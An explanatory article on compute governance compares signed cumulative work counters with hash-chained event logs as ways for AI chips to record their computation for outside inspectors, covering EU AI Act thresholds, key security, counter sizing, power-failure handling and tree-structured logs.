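# Signed cumulative work counters and itemized event logs for AI chips

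## Why AI chips might have to record their own work

Signed cumulative work counters and itemized event logs are two ways an AI chip could record its computing in a form that someone other than the chip's owner could check. The counter keeps one running total, and the log lists separate events. Researchers have proposed both as part of compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI partly through the hardware it runs on. Commercial AI chips do not yet keep either record in a form an outsider could rely on.

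### Chips, operations and thresholds

AI developers do most of their computing on accelerators, chips that apply one instruction to thousands of numbers at the same time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games. They suit neural networks, whose work is almost entirely multiplying large grids of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these multiplications account for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models.

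The usual unit of this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The rate is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at 989 trillion FLOP/s, and assume in a worked example that a real training run achieves half of that. They also give a rule of thumb that the total FLOP for a training run is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^25 FLOP.

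That figure, a one followed by 25 zeros, is also the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If training a general-purpose model took more computation than that, regulators presume that the model has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, deal with any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives mostly practical reasons for counting the operations used in training, even though the worry is about what models can do. Developers can estimate the count before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. The count rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies. Third parties such as cloud providers could in principle check it without seeing the model. Models that took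 more computation to train have also generally been more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of power.

Erben and colleagues concede that the proxy is becoming less reliable. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and some recent models gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering a question, which a training threshold misses. Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed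 to updating it, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission also gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

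### Who checks whom

A record of a chip's work involves an operator, who runs the chip and may have reason to misreport its use, and an inspector, who checks the record. The inspector could be an auditor, a regulator or a treaty body. The operator is not always the developer whom the law holds responsible, because many developers rent chips from cloud companies.

Under the AI Act, developers count their own training compute. The European Commission lets them use either of two methods. They can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Or they can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, as in the rule of thumb above. The Commission asks for an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for honest estimates, but it is wide near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer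 who reports 8×10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04×10^25 and still be within the margin.

Dishonest reports are harder to deal with. Erben and colleagues distinguish a developer who understates a run from one who never declares it. To check for understatement, a regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them, and the researchers would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. However, honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and the same company supplies the inputs to both, so false inputs that agree with each other would pass. The researchers accept that this cross-check cannot detect fraud, and that direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

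Some independent evidence already exists, because cloud companies log which customer used how many chips, and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates this data as usable for monitoring today. It loses much of its value when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. A developer can also split a run across several providers, and then only their combined records show its true size. Erben and colleagues put around 75% of data centres outside Europe, so a European regulator would often depend on foreign governments for access. Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three had relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

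The stakes are higher between states, because the operator may be a government determined to conceal a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspector's job into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of AI chips were what the operator claimed, and confirming that there were no undeclared uses. A record on the chip helps with the first task. It helps with only part of the second, because it can show whether the declarations for a known data centre cover all the work its chips did, but it can't reveal data centres that nobody has found.

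*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to use such evidence, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This argument needs a trustworthy total at least as much as it needs trustworthy explanations. Either could also come from sources other than the chips. Inspectors could visit in person, attach power meters or network monitors, or interview staff, and Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A record on the chip is attractive because it is closest to the work itself.

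### The cryptography involved

Both kinds of record use the same standard tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Someone who keeps only the hash can therefore check later whether a file is the original or an altered copy. An event log applies this to its own entries by hashing each new entry together with the previous entry's hash.

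A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer has a pair of keys, which are mathematically linked large numbers. The signer uses the private key, which must stay secret, to produce signatures that anyone can check with the public key. If a chip signs a message reporting a total of 500, an inspector with the chip's public key can confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody has edited it since. The signature doesn't show that the total is correct, because a chip with a faulty or compromised counter will still put a valid signature on a wrong number.

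Signatures also do not expire, so an operator could answer an inspection in December with a statement that the chip signed in October. To rule this out, the inspector sends a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the answer it signs. A statement signed earlier will not contain the new nonce.

All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Manufacturers can set a secret value permanently into the silicon and design the circuits to use it without releasing it. Anyone who extracted the key could sign any total on any computer. Scher and Thiergart regard extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, and chips that report their own work have the same weakness.

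The last distinction is between trusted state, which must be kept in protected memory on the chip where the operator cannot rewrite it, and ordinary storage. Protected memory is scarce, especially if it must keep its contents without power. The operator's disks are cheap and practically unlimited, but the operator can delete files or replace them with older copies. A designer can combine the two by keeping a long record on disk and only its latest hash on the chip. Checking the file against the hash reveals any change, but the hash cannot be used to recover a file the operator has destroyed.

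### What current chips record

Accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already have built-in performance counters. According to Ansari, who draws on an earlier RAND analysis, the H100's counters track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic over the chip's links to neighbouring chips and the rest of the server. Nvidia provides them to help engineers diagnose slow programs, and software can access them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it. Of the on-chip metering designs Ansari compares, reusing these counters is the cheapest and the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat.

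An accelerator plugs into a host, an ordinary server on which the operator has administrator rights. Monfared and colleagues write that a host with such privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. They found no sealed log on current commercial GPUs, and no tamper-evident record of usage, meaning one that would at least show signs of interference. They name the H100, which dates from 2022, as an example, but make the claim about commercial GPUs in general.

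The newer security features do not reliably record how much work a chip does. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode, for example, encrypts a customer's work so that the host cannot read it, and lets the chip prove which software it is running, so accelerators with signing keys already exist. Monfared and colleagues also point to recent research that broke the mode's protections at low cost. Nvidia does not intend the mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, which an operator with the chips in its own building is well placed to attempt.

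Monfared and colleagues respond by not relying on trusted hardware. In their method, an outside challenger sends the GPU a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A slow reply suggests that the chip is busy with something else, or that it is not the chip the operator claims. They tested several kinds of puzzle and found that the timings shifted with real workloads. They describe the results as heuristic indicators of usage, not proofs, and the heavier puzzles use considerable power. A more basic limit is that a timing test measures the chip only while the test runs, so an inspector who arrives at the end of the month gets no record of the weeks when nobody was testing.

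To provide a history of its work, a chip has to record that work itself. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Baker and colleagues likewise caution that many of the technologies they survey have yet to be built or stress-tested. Counters and logs can therefore be compared only as designs.

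### A site with 10,000 chips

An invented example makes the comparison concrete. A site has 10,000 chips, and each averages 4×10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of the H100's peak, for 30 days. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the site's total for the month is

10,000 × 4×10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04×10^25 FLOP,

or about 1.04×10^21 for each chip. The operator declares that 80% of this, some 8.3×10^24 FLOP, went on serving users, which means running finished models to answer their requests. The other 20%, about 2.1×10^24, went on small training runs.

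The month's total is just over the EU threshold, but that alone breaks no rule, because the threshold applies to the computation used to train one model, not to a site's total. If the declaration is true, all the small runs together total about a fifth of 10^25. If every chip instead spent the month training a single model, that model exceeds the threshold by 4%. Some work is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who uses one model to write private training text for another must count that computation towards the second model's total, even though the chips are doing much the same work as when they serve users.

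How thoroughly an inspector can test the declaration depends on what the chips have recorded. A work counter is a running total of all the work a chip has done. It never decreases, and the chip signs it whenever someone reads it. An event log is an ordered list with one record for each event, such as a job or a memory snapshot, and a hash links each record to the one before it. The two differ in how much storage they need, how well they withstand selective deletion by the operator, what they disclose to inspectors, and how much of the month's activity inspectors can reconstruct from them.

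## The signed cumulative work counter

A work counter is a number, W, in a chip's protected memory, with a circuit that adds to W whenever the chip does work. If a piece of work has size w, the circuit replaces W with W + w. The size w is never negative, and no command subtracts from W or sets it back to zero. When an inspector asks for the total, the chip returns a reading:

reading = Sign(chip ID, W, nonce)

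The ID shows which chip answered, and the nonce shows that the answer is new.

Trusted counters are older than AI governance. Computer scientists wanted them mainly to prevent replay, such as when a customer spends the money in an electronic wallet and then restores an earlier copy of the wallet to spend it again. In 2006, Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues set out the requirements for such a counter in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM*. The counter must keep its value without power. No series of commands may return it to an earlier value. If several commands arrive together, the results must be the same as if the device had handled them one at a time. Even the device's owner should be unable to forge its answers, or to make it behave incorrectly without leaving evidence.

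The rule about simultaneous commands matters because W keeps changing while the chip reads it. If a chip copied a decimal counter in two parts as it passed from 1,999 to 2,000, it could get 1,000 by copying the thousands digit first, or 2,999 by copying the last three digits first. The chip therefore has to copy the whole number in a single step before it signs.

### Taking a reading

The preparation happens before the operator receives the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the chip generates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and gives out the public key before any measurements begin. A trusted authority, such as the manufacturer, certifies that the public key belongs to that chip, and the inspector keeps a register of the certificates.

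To take a reading, the inspector generates a nonce and sends it to the chip, probably over the operator's own network. The chip signs W together with its ID and the nonce, and sends the result back. The network doesn't have to be trustworthy, because changing any part of the message would invalidate the signature. The inspector checks the signature against the registered public key, confirms that the nonce matches, and compares W with the previous reading. If W has fallen, the counter has failed or someone has tampered with it.

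In *TrInc*, Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) designed a small trusted device, little more than a counter and a key, that answers in much the same way. They point out that because the counter can't go down, its current value is at least the value in the latest answer.

Two readings put a limit on the work between them. Suppose the inspector receives the first answer, W₁, at time r₁, and sends the nonce for the second, W₂, at time s₂. The chip must have copied W₁ before r₁ and W₂ after s₂. Everything it did between those times therefore lies within the difference:

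work between r₁ and s₂ ≤ W₂ − W₁

The difference can also include some work done while the messages were in transit, so it is a limit rather than an exact figure. The excess is negligible when readings are a month apart and answers arrive in seconds. Consecutive readings leave no gaps, because each interval begins at the value where the previous one ended.

If the counter on one chip at the example site reads 5.20×10^21 at the start of the month and 6.24×10^21 at the end, the chip did at most 1.04×10^21 FLOP in between. This limit holds even if the operator rebooted the chip, reinstalled its software and erased every disk at the site during the month. A missed reading in the middle of the month doesn't change the limit, because (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) is just W₃ − W₁. The inspector only loses detail about when the work happened. An operator can still refuse to provide the final reading, but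 the inspector will notice that it is missing.

The limit holds only if the meter measures all the work and the private key stays inside the chip. Even then, it applies only to the amount of work, so a month of answering users' requests and a month of training can produce the same difference between counter readings.

### Counters built for other purposes

The performance counters in today's accelerators measure many of the relevant quantities, but users can reset them, so the difference between two readings isn't a reliable measure of the work done between them. If a counter reads 500 and later 700, the chip may have done 200 units of work, or someone may have reset the counter between the readings, after the chip had done any amount of work.

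Other trusted counters can't go backwards but count events rather than amounts. The best known is in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most PCs, whose counter goes up by one each time software sends an increment command. If a chip counted jobs this way, answering one question and training a model for three weeks would each add one. Levin and colleagues' counter can jump by any amount, but the device's owner chooses the new value. A work counter must rise automatically, in proportion to the work, whether or not the operator wants it to.

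A clock also only goes forward, but it advances even while the chip is idle. In Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its system for running protected programs on a processor, Intel provided trusted time for rules with deadlines and, as a separate service, a monotonic counter (one that never goes down) to protect against replay. Elapsed time does set a crude upper limit on work. An H100 running at its peak for 30 days could do 2.56×10^21 FLOP, about two and a half times what each chip did in the example. The chip doesn't need a trusted clock for its work counter, because the inspector can note the time of each reading.

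The most similar mechanism is an allowance that counts down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing, and holds a number called a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases the allowance by a set amount. Each operation then subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops working, which in effect disables the chip.

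Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. This would be faster to introduce, but a physical attack on a single point might defeat it. With embedded blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

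With an allowance, the chip supplies the nonce and the outside party signs, the reverse of a counter reading, so the chip needs no private key for an attacker to extract. Losing power is also harmless, because the allowance returns to zero and the chip waits for a new licence, whereas a work counter that returned to zero would have lost the evidence. But an allowance is a poor record, because the authoriser can add up the licences to find the most a chip could have done, but can't tell how much of the allowance the operator used. It also demands much more of the operator, who must trust the authoriser to keep issuing licences. If both sides accept that, one rising counter could both record work and limit it. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Petrie, suggest that a chip could require a new licence whenever its total reaches a set limit.

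### What to count

The definition doesn't specify the unit of work. The obvious choice is the FLOP, because the law uses it, but a declaration may count FLOPs differently from the hardware. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, distinguish the operations that the silicon executes from those that the algorithm requires. In ordinary training, engineers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. This adds operations that the rule of thumb (six times parameters times tokens) leaves out, so an honest developer's counters can show more operations than it declared.

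Number formats cause a larger problem. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a peak speed of 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose cores, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers in its tensor cores (circuits that only multiply matrices), and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. An hour at full speed could add 32 times as much to the counter with 8-bit integers as with 32-bit numbers. If the counter recorded only floating-point operations, an hour of integer work would add nothing. The American reporting rule of 2023, since revoked, avoided this by covering "integer or floating-point operations".

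One remedy is to weight each operation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that thresholds can use total processing performance instead of FLOP or FLOP/s. American export controls use this measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the A100, 312 × 16 and 624 × 8 both equal 4,992, so a weighted counter would advance equally fast in either format. But an inspector couldn't compare a weighted total with a legal threshold of 10^25 plain FLOP. Keeping a separate total for each format would solve both problems and take up a few dozen bytes.

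A simpler meter could measure only the tensor cores. Chips do most of the arithmetic for large language models there, according to studies that Monfared and colleagues cite. But the meter would miss any work that an operator moved to the general-purpose cores. That work would run much more slowly, but a treaty inspector would probably want a counter on those cores too.

Clock cycles are even simpler to count, and O'Gara and colleagues mention them as a possible measure. The count measures how long the chip was running, including time spent waiting for data. Multiplying it by the most operations the chip can do per cycle gives a valid but loose upper limit. For the example site, that limit would be 2.56×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.04×10^25. An operator who had done half of 10^25 FLOP could not prove it with such a counter.

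Memory traffic is misleading in a different way, because no fixed rate converts bytes into FLOP. When a model with 16-bit parameters generates one token for one user, the chip reads two bytes for each parameter and does about two operations with them. If it generates tokens for 100 users together, it does 100 times the arithmetic but still reads the parameters only once. Bytes are more useful as a second total alongside operations, since the ratio of the two gives some indication of what kind of work the chip was doing.

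Energy is attractive because every operation uses some and an inspector can measure it from outside with a meter the operator doesn't control. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and the voltage, all of which the operator can change. Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect on A100s. In the worst case, a power record alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in its declared format. The figure fell to 5.9% when they assumed much stricter conditions, including letting the inspector re-run the declared work. An energy counter inside the chip would have the same weakness if it recorded only energy. It is more promising as a check on an operation counter, because the operator would have to falsify two different kinds of measurement consistently.

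Whatever the unit, useless work raises the total as much as useful work does. An operator can pad the total by having the chips multiply random numbers, for example. The total still includes all the real work, so W₂ − W₁ remains an upper limit on it. But a high total doesn't prove that the chips were doing the work the operator declared. Verifiers can check that by comparing the total with other evidence, such as the number of user requests, or by re-running a sample of the declared jobs.

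### Secure meters

O'Gara and colleagues call the counting component a secure meter. They want it to measure arithmetic operations, tensor-core use, total instructions, memory transfers and data leaving the chip. Users should not be able to control its values. The meter should also work with the chip's other security components so that a protected program can read the values and confirm that they came from that chip.

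They also say that resetting a meter should be impossible except in permitted circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence. This exception is sensible for an allowance, but a cumulative record would lose its earlier count unless the chip added the old value to a permanent total before each reset. That total belongs in a monotonic counter, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as a separate component. One example they give of what it should store is the total number of arithmetic operations a chip has ever performed.

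The third component is a small module that holds the key and signs the counter's value. O'Gara and colleagues think that this module, combined with secure meters, might remove the need to run the measurements in a full trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can run any program. A simpler module has fewer hidden flaws, and engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that it works. However, the module signs whatever number reaches it, so the wiring between meter, counter and module also needs protection.

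According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs contain a general-purpose control processor but no hardware security module, the dedicated component banks use to protect keys. They see a commercial obstacle to adding one, because tightening the security of a feature on the AI chip could mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip. Ansari describes an alternative in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. This processor would be easier to protect physically, but it would create a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

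### How many bits

A counter with too few bits overflows, which means that it passes its largest value and starts again from zero. At 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the H100's peak, a 64-bit counter of single FLOPs overflows after

2^64 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 18,400 seconds,

or about 5.1 hours. The chips in the example average 4×10^14 FLOP/s, so theirs would overflow 56 times in a month. The inspector would see only the remainder, which fits a nearly idle chip as well as a busy one.

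Adding bits takes little memory. At the same 10^15 FLOP/s, an 80-bit counter runs for 38 years before overflowing, which is longer than any accelerator stays in use but leaves little margin if chips become ten or a hundred times faster. A 96-bit counter lasts about 2.5 million years and takes 12 bytes. Levin and colleagues show that a device needs at least log₂(n) bits of memory to give n different answers without repeating itself. By the same argument, a counter that distinguishes every total up to one chip's monthly 1.04×10^21 FLOP needs at least 70 bits.

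A designer who prefers a standard 64-bit counter can make it count in larger steps. If it goes up by one for every 2^20 operations (about a million), it takes around 600 years to overflow at 10^15 FLOP/s. A small register holds the remainder, and if a power cut erases it, about a nanosecond of work goes uncounted.

A complete reading is 124 bytes, made up of a 16-byte chip ID, a 12-byte total, a 32-byte nonce and a 64-byte signature. One reading from each of the site's 10,000 chips would fill 1.24 megabytes.

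### Surviving a power cut

The fastest memory on a chip loses its contents when the power goes off, so if W were stored only there, the operator could erase it by cutting the power. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for protected programs on rented servers. The server's owner can restart a program at any time and give it an old copy of its own data. The program can't detect this by keeping a hash of the latest copy in memory, because the restart erases the hash too. To detect the old copy, the program needs some record that survives the restart, and a counter is enough.

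Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it writes too slowly and wears out too quickly for a chip to save W after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running value in fast memory, copying it to flash about once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores just enough electricity to save the latest value when the power fails. For counts that rise only occasionally, such as the number of licences used, they suggest recording each step by burning a tiny fuse, which no one can reverse.

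The capacitor is a weak point, since an operator who managed to disable it could cut the power just before each hourly save. In a more cautious design, the chip would write to flash at the start of each hour the current total plus the most it could add before the next save, which is 3.56×10^18 FLOP at the H100's peak. After a failed shutdown it would resume from that higher figure, so sudden power cuts could only overstate the work. Each such failure would overstate an honest operator's work only slightly, by at most 0.34% of a chip's monthly total in the example.

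Older trusted counters were much slower than this arrangement requires. Sarmenta and colleagues tested a TPM in an ordinary office PC and found that adding one to its counter took about 0.4 seconds, and signing the result about another second. The chip allowed this only once every 2.1 seconds, and the standard let manufacturers stretch the wait to five seconds to protect the memory from wear. Later TPMs were faster but still fragile. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives a rate of about ten increments a second and a life of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, compare several kinds of counter, among them the replay-protected block in eMMC, a common type of flash storage. Their speeds and limits give the lifetimes in the last two columns:

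| Counter | Time per write | Writes allowed | Life if written non-stop | Life if written hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | about 25 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 2 to 10 hours | 34 to 160 years |
| Intel SGX | 80 to 250 ms | 1.05 million | 1 to 3 days | 120 years |
| eMMC protected block | about 20 ms | 4.3 billion | 2.7 years | 490,000 years |

These lifetimes made the counters impractical for busy servers, which might need a new value for every transaction. The lifetimes are long enough for a work counter that is saved to flash once an hour, and reading the counter doesn't require a write.

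Intel has since dropped support for SGX's counters and trusted time on Linux, and its server processors lack the component that provided them, though the counters remain available on Windows PCs. Some cloud companies use TPM counters instead. Researchers have also moved the counter off the machine. In *ROTE* (2017), Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues spread it across a group of servers that store one another's values, and Hartono and colleagues list a four-server version that takes 1 to 3 milliseconds per write and allows unlimited writes. This design suits a company protecting its data from one compromised machine, but it suits an AI inspector less well because the operator may own every server and could switch them all off together. An inspector could avoid that by running some of the servers, but the chips would then have to stay in contact with them, whereas a counter with its own flash memory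 needs no connection between readings.

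## The itemized event log and what it costs to keep

An event log records detail that a work counter omits. A counter takes up the same few bytes however long the chip runs, while a log keeps growing at a rate that depends on what its designer treats as an event.

### Chaining the entries

Call the entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Let H be a hash function and h₀ a starting value that everyone knows. For each new entry the chip calculates

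hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The latest hash is the head. When an inspector sends a nonce, the chip returns

signed head = Sign(chip ID, n, hₙ, nonce)

where n is the number of entries so far. The operator keeps the entries themselves on ordinary disks. To check them, the inspector starts from h₀, recomputes every hash in turn and compares the last one with the signed head.

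Suppose one chip at the example site served users, trained a small model, then served users again in one month. Each job's entry contains only the work done, in units of 10^18 FLOP. The entries are 520, 208 and 312, which add up to the chip's monthly 1.04×10^21 FLOP. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so let H add the entry to the previous hash, square the result and keep the last four digits, starting from 4321. After the chip has signed its head, the operator changes the second entry on the disk from 208 to 108 to hide almost half of the training.

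| Entry | As the chip recorded it | Hash | After the change | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 5281 | 520 | 5281 |
| 2 | 208 | 9121 | 108 | 1321 |
| 3 | 312 | 1489 | 312 | 6689 |

The altered file produces 6689, but the chip signed 1489, so the inspector knows the file is not the log the chip recorded. The mismatch alone doesn't show which entry changed. The toy function is much too weak for real use, because an operator could get back to 1489 by also changing the third entry to 8,112. Making a compensating change like this isn't practical against SHA-256.

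A hash chain protects log entries only from later changes. If the operator's software labels a training job as serving, the chip will hash the false label like any other. An entry's reliability therefore depends on whether the chip measured its contents or the operator declared them.

Computer scientists first designed such logs for machines that an intruder might take over. In an early scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, an intruder can't read the entries from before the break-in, or change them without detection. As Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2017) explain in *EmLog*, the machine uses a secret key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash. An intruder who finds the current key can't work backwards to the keys that protect older entries.

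That defence assumes that the machine was honest when it wrote the old entries, but an AI chip's operator may intend to cheat from the first day. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume instead that the log's keeper is never trustworthy. Auditors collect signed heads and demand proofs that the log still matches them. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a particular head, the entries under it have no protection.

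### Proving one entry without the rest

A hash chain is awkward for an inspector who wants to check only one entry. To connect entry 5 to the head of a million-entry log, the inspector needs everything that came after it. Crosby and Wallach calculated that, in a chained log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event is present takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. They concluded that chains suit only small logs, or auditors who receive every entry anyway.

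An alternative is to arrange the hashes as a tree. In a log of eight entries, each entry has its own hash. Hashing these in pairs gives four hashes, hashing those in pairs gives two, and hashing the last two together gives a single root, which serves as the head. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies entry 3 and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The inspector hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the signed root, without needing the other seven entries, which stay on the operator's disk.

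The proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes, so doubling the log adds only one. For 80 million entries that is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned about 3,100 bytes because it stored extra information at each point in the tree and connected each entry to the latest version of the log.

Crosby and Wallach adapted hash trees, already common for data that doesn't change, to a log that keeps growing. Once a branch of the tree is full, its hash never changes, so anyone can recompute an old root by leaving out the newer entries. The operator can therefore send a small set of hashes from which the inspector rebuilds both last month's root and today's, which proves that the two versions agree on everything up to last month. In the prototype, these proofs took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, even when two million events separated the versions.

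Each branch can also carry a label describing what lies beneath it. If a flag marks every entry above a certain size and every branch containing such an entry, the inspector can ask for all the large jobs and confirm that none are missing. The designer must choose the labels when the log begins, and they are only as accurate as the entries.

The tree roughly doubled the storage in Crosby and Wallach's test, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14.0 gigabytes of entries. Their software handled 1,750 events a second on one core of an ordinary processor and spent 83% of its time on signatures. An AI chip could avoid most of the signing, since one signature on the head covers every entry before it and the chip has to sign only when an inspector asks.

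### What an entry can describe

The coarsest useful entry covers a whole job. It could give the start and stop times, the chips involved, a hash of the program and the operator's description of the work. Cloud companies already keep similar records for billing. A chip might write only a few such entries a day.

A snapshot entry is a hash of what was in the chip's memory at one moment. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips hash the model weights in their memory at random times, about once every ten days in his worked example. The log holds only the 32-byte hash, and the operator stores the copied memory.

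Entries about communication would help an inspector tell many small jobs from one large one, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ByteDance uses to diagnose stalled training runs. The system records which group of chips is communicating, the type of operation, its place in the sequence, the size of the message and the time. It also records how much data each component has handled in each short period, because timing every piece of data separately would produce far too many records.

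The most fine-grained entries in common use describe kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, such as a single matrix multiplication. Tencent engineers log them continuously on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this log, which records each kernel's name, launch time, duration and the queue on the chip it ran in.

GPU traces do not record the number of operations, though traces from Google's TPUs do, according to *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built from traces of AI workloads. Its tools therefore estimate the FLOP on a GPU from a separate description of the model. An inspector who did the same would be relying on the operator's description, so a log for verification should take the number of operations from the chip's own meter.

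A chip could also write entries on a timer. A 128-byte entry could hold a sequence number (8 bytes), a start time (8), a duration (8), a job ID (16), the operations done in that period (12), the bytes sent to other chips (12), a hash of the program (32) and a hash of the list of chips it communicated with (32). One such entry per minute would show a job's progress without listing each kernel.

### FlexHEG's logs and compute graphs

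Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the most detailed logging proposal for AI chips in *Part II*, the technical volume of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). In their design, a guarantee processor like the one Ansari describes would record each accelerator's work and check it against agreed rules. They want outsiders to be able to audit the processor's design.

Petrie and Aarne's simplest option is to keep a log for auditors. The device takes memory snapshots at random times and stores their hashes in secure hardware. It can also list the kernels it ran and how the chips communicated. In an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be fairly easy to build but slow to use, because skilled engineers would have to check that nobody had designed the workload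 to hide a violation. They suggest sealing the logs until an incident, or releasing them after a delay, to limit what developers must reveal.

The more ambitious option is a compute graph, a record of every operation and the data it used. One entry might mean "multiply block 12 by block 40 and store the result as block 41", and the next "send block 41 to chip 7". Block 41 links the two entries, and a plain list of kernels and times doesn't contain such links. A checker can follow the links in a compute graph backwards from a finished model to find all the computation that went into it.

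Developers could declare the graph in advance or as the work proceeds. Declaring it in advance lets the guarantee processor check the whole plan before anything runs, but this works only if the data doesn't affect the sequence of operations. Many large models don't meet this condition because they send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts depends on the token. For those models, the developer would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would log it and check the graph periodically.

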